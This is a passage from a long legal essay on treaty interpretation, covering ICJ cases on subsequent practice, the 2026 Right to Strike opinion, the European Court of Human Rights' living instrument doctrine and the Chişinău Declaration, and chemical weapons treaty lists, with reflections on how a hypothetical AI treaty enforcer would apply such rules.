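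The International Court of Justice applied a similar test in 2014 in Whaling in the Antarctic, the case about Japan's permits to kill whales for "scientific research". Australia, supported by New Zealand, relied on resolutions of the International Whaling Commission, where every party has a vote, including some that urged states to use non-lethal research methods. The Court found that many of the resolutions had passed without the support of all the parties, and in particular without Japan's, and so were neither a subsequent agreement nor practice that established one. But it accepted that recommendations adopted by consensus or by unanimous vote could be relevant to interpretation.

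Japan still lost, by twelve votes to four, because the Court found the design of its programme unreasonable in relation to its stated scientific aims. The resolutions, passed by majority vote, could not change what "scientific research" meant, but they did have some effect. The Court held that the parties' duty to cooperate with the whaling body obliged them to give due regard to recommendations that they assess non-lethal alternatives.

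Under this approach, any party that objects to a change by practice has something close to a veto over it. This protects states from obligations they never accepted. It also means that in a treaty with 150 parties, practice will seldom meet the test in point (b) on any question important enough to be disputed.

### A right to fish that no treaty mentions

Silence had a larger effect in the part of the San Juan judgment about fishing. People on the Costa Rican bank had long fished in the river to feed themselves, although the river belonged to Nicaragua and the 1858 treaty gave them no fishing rights. Costa Rica claimed that they had gained a right through custom. Nicaragua accepted that the practice was long-standing but said it had merely tolerated the fishing, and that tolerance creates no right.

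The Court agreed with Costa Rica. Because the area was remote and thinly populated, the Court did not expect to find official records of the fishing. It gave particular weight to Nicaragua's failure to deny that a right existed while the practice continued undisturbed for so long. The right it recognised covered only subsistence fishing from the bank and was subject to proper Nicaraguan regulation, for example to protect fish stocks. It didn't extend to fishing from boats, for which the evidence was limited and recent, and which Nicaraguan officials had resisted. Judge Bernardo Sepúlveda-Amor, the one judge to vote against the finding, thought the Court had not shown that anyone regarded the fishing as a legal right.

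Custom is a source of law separate from treaties. It requires a settled practice that states accept as law, but no text. Practice under Article 31(3) only helps to interpret a treaty, and it must be conduct in applying that treaty. The villagers weren't applying the 1858 treaty when they fished, and under the Commission's conclusions their conduct could not count as subsequent practice because they were private people. An AI enforcer that only interpreted treaty clauses would miss a right like theirs, though the state that held the right could still insist on it.

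### The right to strike

The most important recent decision on subsequent practice is the International Court of Justice's *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026). The International Labour Organization (ILO) is a UN agency in which governments, employers and workers make decisions together. It adopted Convention No. 87, on freedom of association, in 1948, and 158 countries have ratified it (Novitz and Hendy, *Workers do not Form Organizations to Play Cards*, 2026). The convention gives workers' organisations the right to organise their "activities" and formulate their "programmes", but it doesn't mention strikes.

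The ILO's supervisory bodies gradually came to interpret the convention as protecting a right to strike. In 1959 its Committee of Experts noted only a "possibility" that banning strikes might breach the convention, but by 1992 it held that the freedom to organise activities "includes recourse to strikes". Employers' representatives had begun to challenge this interpretation in 1989. In 2012 the dispute prevented the ILO's annual conference from examining any individual cases of non-compliance. After years of failed negotiation, the ILO's Governing Body referred the question to the Court in November 2023.

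On 21 May 2026 the Court advised, by ten votes to four, that the convention protects the right to strike. It began with the text, in which "activities" ordinarily covers any action taken to pursue an objective. The convention defines workers' organisations as those that aim to further and defend workers' interests, and strikes are one of the main ways they do this. The convention lets national law decide how far its guarantees apply to the armed forces and the police, and requires everyone to respect the law of the land, but nothing in it excludes strikes. The Court concluded that the ordinary meaning of the terms, in light of the convention's purpose, supported a right to strike.

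The Court then looked for later agreement between the parties. They had made no subsequent agreement, so point (a) did not apply. Under point (b), a "significant majority" of them had accepted the supervisory bodies' reading, but a number had challenged it over the years, and some did so again before the Court. Their opposition ruled out an agreed practice. The Court also could not tell from national laws and court decisions on strikes what the parties had agreed the convention meant.

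The Court's reasoning up to this point follows the whaling judgment. It then turned to Article 31(3)(c), which brings in "relevant rules of international law applicable in the relations between the parties", and looked at two human rights covenants from 1966. The covenant on economic and social rights expressly protects the right to strike. The covenant on civil and political rights mentions only freedom of association, but for more than 25 years the committee that supervises it has read that freedom as including strikes. Neither covenant binds every party to Convention No. 87. The Court held that a rule need not bind all of them if it expresses their "common understanding", and that an interpreter may presume such an understanding where nearly all of them have accepted the rule.

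The overlap was very high, with only eight parties to Convention No. 87 outside the first covenant and seven outside the second. The Court considered each of the four that had joined neither. The Comoros had told the ILO that its law recognised the right to strike, Cuba that its law did not prohibit strikes, and Kiribati that it had amended its strike legislation at the ILO's request. Saint Lucia had said nothing, and the Court took its silence as a sign that it shared the understanding. Four other states, Bangladesh, Costa Rica, Japan and Switzerland, had opposed the right in the proceedings. The Court answered that Costa Rica and Switzerland had made no reservation to the covenant's article on trade unions and strikes, and that Japan and Bangladesh had made statements that didn't exclude the right.

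This is the weakest part of the opinion. A state can, without contradiction, accept a right to strike under the 1966 covenant and deny that the 1948 convention contains one, as Switzerland and Costa Rica appear to have done. The Court found that open dissent about Convention No. 87 was enough to defeat agreement under point (b), but under point (c) it found a "common understanding" of the same convention among the same states.

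Under Article 32, the Court looked first at the drafting records, which posed a difficulty for the majority. In 1948 the ILO's secretariat had reported that several governments thought the convention concerned freedom of association and not the right to strike, and it seemed to agree with them. But the secretariat had asked governments only about strikes by public officials, and most had answered only that question. The Court therefore called the records inconclusive.

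The Court also found support for its reading in other sources. It treated the majority's practice, which had not satisfied point (b), as a supplementary means, and cited a 2015 statement by the government members of the ILO's Governing Body that freedom of association cannot be fully realised without a right to strike. It gave "great weight" to the supervisory bodies' views, though it said it was free to disagree with them, and pointed to regional human rights treaties that link strikes to freedom of association. It did not decide the content, scope or conditions of the right to strike.

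### What the dissenters objected to

The four judges in the minority, Peter Tomka, Ronny Abraham, Xue Hanqin and Mahmoud Hmoud, objected mainly to how the majority had found consent. *(Un)Common Understandings* (2026), a post by Julius Nippert and Simon Geiersbach on the German international law blog Völkerrechtsblog, sets out the judges' arguments about the covenants. Tomka read "the parties" in point (c) as all the parties, and called the search for a shared rule without clear criteria "inherently speculative". He also complained that the majority had repeatedly treated inaction as consent. Hmoud warned that importing rules this way could bind states indirectly against their will.

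Tomka and Xue thought the majority relied too much on statements by the covenants' committees and too little on the covenants' own provisions. Abraham called the reasoning circular. The majority used the committees' readings to interpret the covenants, and then used the covenants to interpret Convention No. 87, without first showing how much legal weight the committees' readings deserve.

Tomka also disputed the evidence under Article 32. As Julia Emtseva reports in Völkerrechtsblog's *Workers of the World, Unite… and Strike?* (2026), he thought the drafting records left "little doubt" that nobody intended to include a right to strike, and accused the majority of "cherry-picking". In his view, readings that states had "repeatedly and persistently contested" could not guide the Court. Xue called the opinion an "exercise of human rights advocacy". Novitz and Hendy, by contrast, find a demand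 for collective bargaining, including the right to strike, in the conference debates of the time, and are surprised only that the Court wasn't unanimous. Since lawyers have drawn three different conclusions from the same records, "inconclusive" seems a fair description, but Emtseva is right to wonder whether courts will now find drafting records inconclusive whenever the text already supports the result they want.

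Some of the majority had doubts too. Judge Georg Nolte, who had led the International Law Commission's work on its 2018 conclusions, accepted that consent can be informal but questioned whether Saint Lucia's silence alone could show it. He would have used the covenants under Article 32, which requires less consent from the parties. He has a good point about silence. The Commission's caution about silence in response to committee reports doesn't strictly apply here, because its definition of such committees excludes organs of an international organisation. But the reason for caution is much the same, since Saint Lucia had merely failed to contradict a committee. Nippert and Geiersbach are less worried. They think that decades without an objection contribute to a common understanding, and that denying this would treat Saint Lucia as a bystander to its own treaty. They fault the Court for offering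 no theory of when silence counts. Pradhan (2026), in *The Right Result, the Wrong Reasoning?*, likewise supports the outcome but argues for reasoning that keeps closer to state consent.

### Was the opinion evolutive?

The Court presented the right to strike as part of the ordinary meaning of a broad word, without specifying whether that was the meaning in 1948 or in 2026. It took its definition of "strike" from an ILO compilation published in 2018. The opinion doesn't call this reading evolutive or mention the presumption from the San Juan case. It comes closest when it remarks that the supervisory bodies had "progressively" recognised the right.

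Some supporters of the right to strike had not wanted it described as the product of a "living instrument" theory. Before the opinion, *From the Shop Floor to World Court*, a post on the American labour law blog OnLabor, argued that the right had not been read into the convention later but "had always been there". Its best evidence was that the ILO's Committee on Freedom of Association, most of whose first members had negotiated the convention, said as early as 1952 that freedom of association protected strikes. The International Court of Justice described that case more cautiously, saying that it concerned a different convention and that the committee did not say then whether Convention No. 87 protected strikes.

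The opinion is also hard to classify from outside. Strikes were familiar in 1948, so the facts had not changed, and there is no sign that "activities" had acquired a new sense. The Court applied a fixed meaning if the word covered strikes from the start, but the convention's meaning has changed if the drafters understood it to leave strikes out. The Court found the drafters' intention unclear, so its findings don't settle which of these happened. The material around the text did change, and came to include the 1966 covenants, the committees' reports and the attitude of most governments. An interpreter confined to materials from 1948 would have had only the text and ambiguous records.

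The opinion is advisory, and the ILO still has to decide how to respond. Third World Network reported the ILO's statement that its Governing Body was expected to consider the opinion and any follow-up at its November 2026 session. A decision could end the deadlock over the supervisory bodies' work, but it could hardly count by itself as an agreement between the parties, since only 28 of the Governing Body's 56 regular members represent governments.

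### Where interpretation becomes modification

When all the parties do agree, a court has to decide how far their practice can depart from the text. In 1966 the International Law Commission proposed an article that would have let practice modify a treaty if it showed that the parties had agreed to the change. The proposal drew on a 1963 arbitration between France and the United States over air routes, in which the tribunal had treated the two states' conduct as a possible source of modification as well as a guide to meaning. The conference that adopted the Vienna Convention deleted the article by a large majority. Governments disliked it because many constitutions require a parliament to approve treaties, and the article would have let officials change a state's obligations simply by how they behaved.

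The deletion left a gap in the rules, but it didn't forbid modification by practice. Something very like such modification had already happened at the United Nations. Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, most Security Council decisions need a set number of votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". An abstention doesn't look like a concurring vote, but the Council had long treated resolutions as adopted when a permanent member abstained. In the 1971 Namibia case, where the Court also called the "sacred trust" evolutionary, South Africa argued that the resolution asking for the Court's opinion was invalid because two permanent members had abstained.

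The Court rejected the argument. It said that the Council's presidents and members, particularly the permanent members, had for many years consistently interpreted a voluntary abstention as no bar to a resolution, and that UN members generally had accepted this. The practice had continued unchanged after a 1965 amendment raised the number of votes required from seven to nine but kept the wording about concurring votes.

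The Court described the members' practice as interpretation, which is defensible if "concurring" can be read as "not opposing". A stricter reader would say that the members had rewritten the Charter without using its amendment procedure. The San Juan judgment is ambiguous in the same way. The Court accepted that a tacit agreement could depart from the parties' original intent, but didn't say whether it could also depart from the treaty's words.

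In 2018 the International Law Commission adopted a presumption that when parties agree on something in applying a treaty, they intend to interpret it, "not to amend or to modify it". The Commission added that states and courts have not generally recognised a power to modify treaties by practice, and it left the ordinary rules on amendment unchanged. The presumption settles how to classify doubtful conduct but provides no test for when a reading goes beyond interpretation. It may even encourage courts to define interpretation more broadly, because practice they cannot describe as interpretation might have no effect.

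In the specimen clause, the parties could probably settle by practice that "peaceful" includes medical research for soldiers, since the word can have that meaning. But if for fifteen years they all openly allowed commercial training runs of up to 3 × 10^26 operations, no reading of "10^26" would cover what they did. An enforcer that followed the presumption would keep refusing runs above 10^26 until the parties amended the treaty, even though every party had stopped caring about the limit. That may annoy them, but an enforcer that updated the number by itself would be making a change that the treaty reserves to the parties.

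### What a machine would need to apply these tests

No court has considered how a machine should find subsequent practice, so what follows is inference from the human rules. An AI enforcer would need more than a large collection of things that states have done. For each item, it would have to know who acted and whether they were applying this treaty. If the defence ministry's laboratory trains a vaccine model, that is probably conduct of the state. If a private company does the same, it isn't, although the government's decision to license the company would be. (Whether an AI agent's own decisions could count as its state's practice, and how someone might falsify the record, are questions for a later section.)

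For an AI treaty, the hardest thing to establish is likely to be that the other parties knew about a practice. Anyone passing can see fishermen on a riverbank, but a training run inside a military data centre may be secret. Even a hundred secret runs based on the same reading of "peaceful" would show only what one government thinks, because other governments can't accept a reading they have never heard of. The enforcer's own logs would have the same weakness as the British report of 1912 unless the other parties saw them.

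Deciding whether a state has accepted a practice requires a judgment about its silence. A state may say nothing because it agrees, because it hasn't noticed, or because it wants to avoid a dispute at the time. Lawyers ask whether the circumstances called for a reaction, which depends on how much the state knew, what was at stake for it and how long it waited. A machine could weigh the same factors, but it would need some instruction about them, since the Court's judges could not agree about Saint Lucia even though they had the whole file.

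Suppose the AI treaty has forty parties. Thirty-one publish guidance treating vaccine research for soldiers as "peaceful", two object in writing, and seven say nothing. Under Article 31(3)(b), the two objections are enough to prevent an agreement, so the seven silent states don't matter. Under Article 32, the guidance may still confirm a reading that the enforcer has reached on other grounds, or help settle the word's meaning if it is ambiguous. On the approach in the Right to Strike opinion, the enforcer might go further and find a common understanding if nearly all forty, perhaps including the two objectors, had also joined another treaty that defined "peaceful" in the same way. Whether the vaccine run goes ahead could depend on which of these rules the designers built in. A system that learned only that "most parties allow this" could not apply any of them properly, because it would not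 know who objected.

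## How has the European Court of Human Rights updated its convention, and how have states responded?

For almost fifty years, the European Court of Human Rights has read its treaty by present-day standards, without waiting for every government to agree. Under the Vienna Convention's rule on subsequent practice, two objecting states out of forty can stop a treaty's meaning from changing, but in Strasbourg they might well fail.

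The European Convention on Human Rights, signed in 1950, binds the 46 members of the Council of Europe, an organisation separate from the European Union. Individuals can use it to sue governments. A state that loses must obey the final judgment, but the Court cannot force it to comply. The Committee of Ministers, on which all the member governments sit, supervises compliance.

### Three strokes of the birch

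The European Court of Human Rights' approach takes its name from a line in its judgment in *Tyrer v. The United Kingdom* (1978). In March 1972 a juvenile court on the Isle of Man, a British dependency with its own parliament and laws, sentenced 15-year-old Anthony Tyrer to three strokes of the birch for assaulting a senior pupil at his school. Seven weeks later, after he lost his appeal, two policemen held him over a table while a third beat him, leaving him sore for about a week and a half.

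Article 3 of the convention forbids torture and "inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment". The judges agreed that the birching was neither torture nor inhuman punishment, so they had to decide whether it was degrading. The island's attorney-general argued that birching didn't outrage local opinion. He cited a 31 to 1 vote in the island's parliament to keep it for violent crimes by young men, and a petition in its favour with 31,000 signatures, on an island with about 45,000 voters. The Court replied that people might think birching deterred crime because it degraded the offender.

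The court then said that the convention "is a living instrument" and "must be interpreted in the light of present-day conditions". It added that it could not help being influenced by the "commonly accepted standards" in the member states' penal policy. It held by six votes to one that the punishment was degrading.

The Court gave little evidence for such an influential sentence. It cited no survey of national laws. It observed only later, when dealing with a separate argument about local needs, that the great majority of member states did not, "it appears", use judicial corporal punishment. Britain had abolished the punishment on the mainland in 1948, before the convention existed. The Court never explained what "degrading" had meant in 1950 or when that meaning had changed, and much of its reasoning didn't require a change. It objected that officials had inflicted violence on a boy whom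 they treated "as an object in the power of the authorities", which would have been as true in 1950. As in the dispute over "commerce" on the San Juan, the statement of principle may not have been needed to reach the result.

The dissenter was the British judge, Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice, who had earlier sat on the International Court of Justice. He accepted that modern opinion had come to see corporal punishment as undesirable, but denied that this made it degrading, at least for juveniles. He admitted that his own schooling might influence his view. Beatings had been routine at his school, and he could not remember any boy who felt debased by one. He thought the majority was using Article 3 for "indirect penal reform".

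Fitzmaurice's logical argument is stronger than his appeal to his school memories. A country may give up birching because it doesn't deter, or because it brutalises the people who do it. The fact that most countries have stopped doesn't show that they think birching is degrading, let alone that the treaty forbids it. Subsequent practice is hard to prove for the same reason. But Fitzmaurice didn't argue that the meaning was fixed in 1950. He wrote that Article 3 defines none of its terms, so the Court has to supply the meaning, and he appealed to how people had generally regarded the beating of juveniles "hitherto". He and the majority disagreed mostly about whose opinions count and how closely those opinions must relate to the treaty's word "degrading".

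Niehaus (2023), in *Interpretation in International Law*, cites the jurist Jan Helgesen, who calls a court's interpretation "evolutive" when it answers new facts and "dynamic" when it gives a new answer to old facts. Most lawyers use "evolutive" for both. Tyrer's case is dynamic in Helgesen's sense because birching was already an old practice when the states signed the convention, so the judge can't explain the result by pointing to an invention or a new problem.

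### How the Court decides that standards have moved

In later cases the Court has usually looked for a European consensus, meaning broad agreement in the laws of the member states. It also considers other treaties and developments outside Europe. It weighs these against the margin of appreciation, the latitude it leaves to national authorities because they know local conditions better. A strong consensus tends to narrow the margin, and disagreement among states tends to widen it. Some of the Court's best-known decisions show that it does not apply these factors mechanically.

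Christine Goodwin was a transgender woman whom British law still treated as a man, including for marriage and pension age. In 1998 the Court had rejected similar complaints against Britain by eleven votes to nine, partly because European states had no common approach. In 2002 it ruled unanimously for Goodwin. European states still had no common approach to the practical problems, but the Court gave more weight to what it called a "continuing international trend" towards legal recognition, citing changes in Australia and New Zealand among its evidence. It also held that the words "men and women" in the convention's article on marriage no longer had to be defined by purely biological criteria. Britain passed its Gender Recognition Act in 2004.

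Goodwin's case shows how much a court's decision can depend on which countries it compares. The court had reason to wait if it considered only Europe, but a wider comparison supported acting, and the convention doesn't specify which countries to consider.

In Bayatyan v. Armenia (2011), the evidence from Europe was much stronger but the text was a bigger obstacle. Vahan Bayatyan, a Jehovah's Witness, had gone to prison for refusing military service. The convention protects freedom of conscience, but its article on forced labour mentions conscientious objectors "in countries where they are recognised". Since the 1960s the European Commission of Human Rights, which used to screen cases for the Court, had inferred that each state could decide whether to recognise them. The Court abandoned that reading by sixteen votes to one. It relied on the drafting records, which advocates of fixed meaning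 usually cite, to find that the phrase served only to define forced labour and was never meant to limit freedom of conscience. It also noted that nearly every member state that had ever had conscription had introduced an alternative, and that Armenia had promised to do so when it joined the Council of Europe.

The death penalty was harder still, because Article 2 of the convention expressly allows it. In a 1989 extradition case, Soering v. United Kingdom, Amnesty International argued that evolving standards in Western Europe had made capital punishment inhuman and degrading. The European Court of Human Rights repeated its sentence about the living instrument but rejected the argument. In 1983 the states had opened an optional protocol abolishing the death penalty in peacetime, and the Court took this as a sign that they wanted to change the rule by formal amendment, each at its own pace.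 (It blocked the extradition anyway, because of the long wait on death row.)

In Al-Saadoon and Mufdhi v. United Kingdom (2010), British forces in Iraq had handed over to the Iraqi authorities two men who faced a possible death sentence for killing British soldiers. By the time of the judgment, a further protocol abolished the death penalty in all circumstances. All but two member states had signed it, and all but three of the signatories had ratified it. The Court said that these figures, together with the states' consistent refusal to execute anyone, strongly indicated that Article 2 itself had been amended.

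This is the closest the Court has come to saying that practice can change a treaty's words, but it is awkward in two ways. The test for subsequent practice requires all the parties to agree, and five had not ratified the protocol, though none was carrying out executions. Also, in 1989 the Court had treated the existence of an optional protocol as a reason not to update the convention, while in 2010 it treated wide acceptance of another one as a reason to do so. Both decisions are defensible, since a protocol that few states have joined is different evidence from one that nearly all have joined, but the Court did not say how many states must join before a protocol supports an update. The British government had little reason to be surprised, because it had itself ratified the protocol at issue in 2010.

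Even a clear majority of states doesn't always decide a case. In A, B and C v. Ireland (2010), the Court accepted that a substantial majority of member states allowed abortion on wider grounds than Ireland did. It still left the matter largely to Ireland, because moral disagreement there was deep and Europe had no consensus on when life begins. An interpreter could therefore find a consensus for wider access by looking at abortion laws, or no consensus by looking at views on when life begins.

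### Where the Court stopped, and where one judge thought it should have

In Johnston v. Ireland (1986), the Court refused to update the convention to include a right to divorce. Roy Johnston had separated from his wife and had a daughter with another woman, whom he could not marry because the Irish constitution prohibited divorce, which nearly every other member state allowed. The Court held that it could not use evolutive interpretation to derive a right "not included therein at the outset", particularly where the drafters had left it out on purpose. The drafters had based the convention's article on marriage on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights but deliberately dropped the Declaration's reference to the dissolution of marriage.

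Johnston is hard to reconcile with Al-Saadoon. In Johnston, the court followed the convention's deliberate silence on divorce even though almost all states allowed it, while in Al-Saadoon it let almost universal practice override the convention's express permission for the death penalty. The best explanation is probably that formal commitments count for more than parallel changes in domestic law, since the states had signed a protocol against the death penalty but nothing comparable about divorce. That would be a sensible rule, but it doesn't explain why Goodwin won without any such protocol.

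In the most disputed recent case, Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v. Switzerland (2024), an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women sued over the health effects of heatwaves. The convention has no article on the environment, and the member governments had never adopted proposals to add one. The Court held, by sixteen votes to one, that the right to respect for private and family life includes effective state protection against serious harm from climate change, and that Switzerland had failed to provide it.

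Judge Tim Eicke, the British member of the Court, dissented on that point, though he agreed that the Swiss courts had wrongly refused to hear the association. He thought the majority had created a new right and exceeded the limits of evolutive interpretation. In Helgesen's terms, the majority could reply that it had responded to new facts. The Court had applied the same article to industrial pollution since the 1990s, and a dangerous heatwave also affects people in their homes. Whether this extends an old right or invents a new one depends on how abstractly one describes the old right, which is the difficulty Dworkin's congressman raised. Both chambers of the Swiss parliament responded to the judgment by declaring that Switzerland was already doing enough.

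### What the rulings did to national law, and what criticism did to the Court

In *International Courts as Agents of Legal Change* (2014), Laurence Helfer and Erik Voeten found that when the Court ruled against one country on the rights of lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender people, other countries became substantially more likely to change their laws too. The effect was especially large where public acceptance was low, provided that national courts could rely on the judgment or the government was not ideologically opposed. The Court's updates would matter much less if they only followed changes that states were making anyway. To separate the effect of the rulings from the general liberal trend, Helfer and Voeten compared policies on which the Court had ruled with others in the same field on which it had not, across all the Council of Europe's members.

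The comparison makes it less likely that the trends merely coincided, but it can't rule that out, since the Court may receive cases on the issues where change is already near. The finding also covers only one field, in which the Court was widening rights. If the finding is right, it complicates the consensus method, because states that change their laws in response to a judgment become part of the consensus the Court finds in its next case. The Court's earlier rulings may therefore have produced some of the agreement it cites.

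States also influence the Court. Øyvind Stiansen and Erik Voeten's *Backlash and Judicial Restraint* (2020) found that, as governments criticised the Court, it showed more restraint towards established democracies, the source of much of the new criticism. This is consistent with judges giving way under pressure, but governments also nominate the candidates for the bench and can choose cautious ones. Either pressure or nominations can serve a state that wants the convention's meaning to stop changing.

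### From a protocol to a political declaration

Governments have tried to restrain the Court by formal amendment. After a 2012 conference in Brighton, they adopted Protocol 15, which added the margin of appreciation and the principle of subsidiarity (that states have primary responsibility for protecting rights) to the convention's preamble. It also shortened the time limit for applications. The protocol came into force in 2021, once every party had ratified it. It didn't mention evolutive interpretation or overturn any ruling, and the amended preamble leaves the margin subject to the Court's supervision.

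The next attempt was faster and more specific. In May 2025 nine governments, led by Denmark and Italy, published an open letter asking whether the Court had in some cases extended the convention too far beyond its original intentions, especially on the expulsion of foreign criminals. Lina Sophie Möller traces what followed in *Crossing a Line in Plain Sight* (Verfassungsblog, 2026). In December 2025, alongside a ministerial meeting in Strasbourg, 27 states issued a sharper joint statement calling for a more restrictive application of Article 3 and of Article 8, which protects private and family life. Germany, France and Turkey were among those that did not join. The ministers at the meeting asked an expert committee to draft a text for all the members.

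The result was the Chişinău Declaration, which the foreign ministers of all 46 states adopted by consensus on 15 May 2026 (Kanstinger 2026, *Committee of Ministers*). To reach consensus, the states accepted a milder text. It omits two passages that, according to Verfassungsblog, were in the expert committee's draft. One would have made the Court's development of the convention a subject of political dialogue between the judges and the states, and the other referred to pending cases about migrants turned back at the border with Belarus.

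EIN's *New Council of Europe declaration clarifies ECHR interpretation in immigration and asylum* reproduces the declaration's English text, in which the states accept that the Court "authoritatively interprets the Convention" and that the convention is a living instrument. They reaffirm their unconditional duty to obey final judgments in their own cases. But they say that some of today's migration problems were unforeseen when the states drafted the convention or have changed greatly since, and they want the Court to give "appropriate consideration to present-day conditions". Solicitors Journal's *The Chișinău Political Declaration* describes this use of the living instrument doctrine as slightly unusual, because lawyers normally invoke it to widen rights. The British government promised "a more modern interpretation" that would make it easier to deport serious criminals.

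The method in Tyrer's case could also narrow a right if conditions or opinions became harsher, because it lets present-day conditions determine the meaning. In the declaration's passage on Article 3, however, the states ask that the minimum level of severity for inhuman or degrading treatment "remain high and constant". A constant threshold suggests fixed meaning, and Tyrer might have lost if the Court had applied one in 1978. Yet the same paragraph also describes the assessment as relative and dependent on all the circumstances, much as the Court did in his case. Governments could therefore sign it whether they wanted a stable threshold or a flexible one.

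### Does the declaration bind the judges?

In *The Chișinău Declaration*, Stephanie Needleman (2026) of the British legal charity JUSTICE takes the common view that the declaration is not legally binding and doesn't amend the convention, but that such declarations can carry significant political weight. Daniel Thym, writing for Strasbourg Observers (2026), a blog on the Court, similarly thinks a declaration can influence interpretation while the Court keeps the final say on what it means.

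The international lawyer André de Hoogh goes further in the comments below Möller's article on Verfassungsblog. He considers the text a subsequent agreement, which the judges must take into account but need not follow, because all the parties to the convention adopted it together. Another reader, Szymon Kucharski, suggests that it is only an interpretative declaration, a unilateral statement of how a state understands a treaty, and points out that the governments could have drafted a protocol. De Hoogh replies that a statement by every party is no longer unilateral.

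Möller objects that human rights treaties are different because states don't keep them in return for other states' compliance, and the people they protect have no vote in the Committee of Ministers. Möller cites Judge Robert Spano, who wrote in a 2014 case about wartime detention that state practice that widens rights is fundamentally different from practice that restricts them.

De Hoogh has the better argument about form, because Article 31 does not distinguish between agreements that widen rights and agreements that narrow them. If the Court relies on consensus among states to expand rights, it needs a reason not to do the same when the consensus favors narrowing them. The convention's purpose of protecting individuals may be that reason, but then the Court is following that purpose and not just the consensus.

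The declaration's content, though, gives the Court less to take into account than either side suggests. Möller reads it as confining Article 3 to "very exceptional circumstances", but those words appear in a paragraph that concerns only the quality of healthcare in the country to which someone is sent, and that paragraph refers to the Court's own case law for their meaning. On poverty and prison conditions, the states write that national courts "may benefit from further guidance". In the Austrian government's German version, the Council of Europe's *Erklärung von Chisinau* (2026), they add that they await with interest the Court's guidance on applying the convention in its present context. Since the states are mainly asking the Court for guidance, it is difficult to treat the declaration as instructions to the Court.

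The declaration therefore mostly puts pressure on the Court. According to the Council of Europe's *Draft Minutes* (2026), the Court's president, Mattias Guyomar, told the session that adopted the declaration that the convention was a living instrument and that the Court's credibility, legitimacy and viability depended on its independence. His remarks were firm but general. *The Chisinau Declaration on the ECHR and Migration*, an account of a discussion at the British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL), reports that speakers remembered a more combative Court in 2018, when it openly challenged parts of an earlier draft declaration. The pending border cases will be a better test of the Court's response than the speeches. If it rules for the governments, though, outsiders will struggle to tell whether the declaration persuaded the Court, frightened it or made no difference.

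### What an AI enforcer could borrow

An AI enforcer could probably use some of the Strasbourg Court's methods, though this too is inference. It could survey the parties' laws and count their formal commitments, probably faster and more completely than the judges did in 1978. It could also apply a margin of appreciation. If the parties to the specimen clause disagreed about whether vaccine research for soldiers was "peaceful", the enforcer could accept the defence ministry's reading, as long as some national body had examined the run and given reasons. The Court does something similar when it declines to replace a national court's careful balancing with its own.

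The usual justification for updating the convention does not transfer easily to the specimen clause. The convention protects individuals against governments, so when its meaning is in doubt a judge has some reason to favour the individual. The specimen clause is a bargain between states. Reading "peaceful" more narrowly restrains one state's laboratory and reassures its rivals, and reading it more widely does the reverse, so a judge cannot choose between the readings by asking which is more protective. That leaves only the count of states, and as the abortion case shows, the result can depend on what one counts.

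The Court also has safeguards that a machine would have only if somebody built them. Before it ruled against birching, it heard the Isle of Man's attorney-general defend the practice, and it published its reasons together with Fitzmaurice's attack on them. It rejected claims like Goodwin's in 1998 before accepting hers in 2002. When it goes further than governments will tolerate, they can delay, as Switzerland did over climate policy, and negotiate what compliance requires. Delay harms the people who won their cases, but it also limits the damage from a mistaken update. If an AI enforcer narrowed its reading of "peaceful" overnight and blocked the vaccine run, the ministry would already have complied by the time it learned of the new meaning from the refusal.

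## What happens to fixed terms when technology changes?

An AI enforcer that never updated a term's meaning could not surprise a ministry with a new reading, but it would still have to apply old words to new technology. Weapons treaties have had this problem for a century. The two main chemical weapons treaties are worth comparing because one is short and general and the other is long and detailed.

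### Tear gas and novichok

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 has fewer than 350 words. It bans the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and "all analogous liquids, materials or devices", without listing any chemicals. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is about 200 pages long, and its annex lists particular chemicals and families of chemicals.

Canfil (2026) argues in *Convergent Flexibility* that the short treaty worked better as technology changed. In March 1965 the world learned that American and South Vietnamese forces were using tear gas in combat, including types much stronger than the older ones. The United States had signed the protocol but never ratified it. Richard Nixon's government wanted to join to strengthen its position in new arms talks, and reviewed whether it could do so and still use tear gas. The review concluded in 1969 that opinion probably favoured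 the reading that the protocol covered tear gas. Of America's allies, only Australia and Portugal would openly support the American view. In 1975 President Gerald Ford renounced most uses of tear gas in war, and the United States joined the protocol with its text unchanged.

The Soviet Union developed Novichok nerve agents in secret and did not disclose them while states were negotiating the 1993 convention. In March 2018 someone used one in Salisbury, England, against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter, who both survived. The agent was not on the convention's list.

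The convention has a quicker procedure for technical changes to its annexes than for amendments to its articles. The 41-member Executive Council makes a recommendation, which takes effect unless a party objects within 90 days. If one does, the conference of all the parties decides, by a two-thirds vote if it can't reach consensus. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two broad chemical families, which by one estimate covered at least 3 × 10^11 possible molecules. Russia objected, and its rival proposal would have covered only seven molecules from those families, plus some other chemicals. The conference adopted a compromise by consensus in November 2019, 20 months after the attack, and the change took effect in June 2020. Canfil writes that the change required Russia's agreement, but the other parties could in principle have outvoted Russia and chose to negotiate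 instead.

Two months later, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related agent that was not on the new list either.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's general ban covered novichok from the start, even though its list of chemicals omitted the agent. Article II defines chemical weapons by purpose, so any toxic chemical counts unless it is intended for a permitted use, in types and quantities that suit that use. The list mainly determines what states must declare, how much they may hold and what inspectors routinely check. Canfil therefore goes too far in concluding that other states could not find Russia in breach over Salisbury because novichok was unlisted. Britain accused Russia of breaking the convention while the agent was still unlisted, and Russia denied responsibility. An AI enforcer could easily apply a list but would struggle to judge purpose, so its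 designers would be tempted to rely on the list, even though it goes out of date as new agents appear.

### Why some rules last

Canfil's thesis rests on a distinction between two kinds of imprecision that Canfil thinks political scientists lump together. A vague term has unclear boundaries, so opposing readings are equally plausible and states argue. A general term names a wide category, and a new thing either belongs to it or doesn't. A ban on horse-drawn carriages in a park would not have covered the first cars, but a ban on "vehicles" would have. Even states with opposed interests should therefore interpret a general term the same way, usually restrictively.

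To test this, Canfil ran a writing contest with about $25,000 in prizes. The 450 participants had legal training, and most were advanced students or recent graduates of American law schools. Each wrote a legal opinion for a client on whether a new satellite counted towards a limit in an invented treaty. The satellite's orbit was either ordinary or a strange one that the treaty's drafters hadn't foreseen. The treaty's wording was either specific (a "planetary barycenter") or more general (a "gravitational centerpoint"). The client was either a neutral registry or the government that had built the satellite and wanted to launch it.

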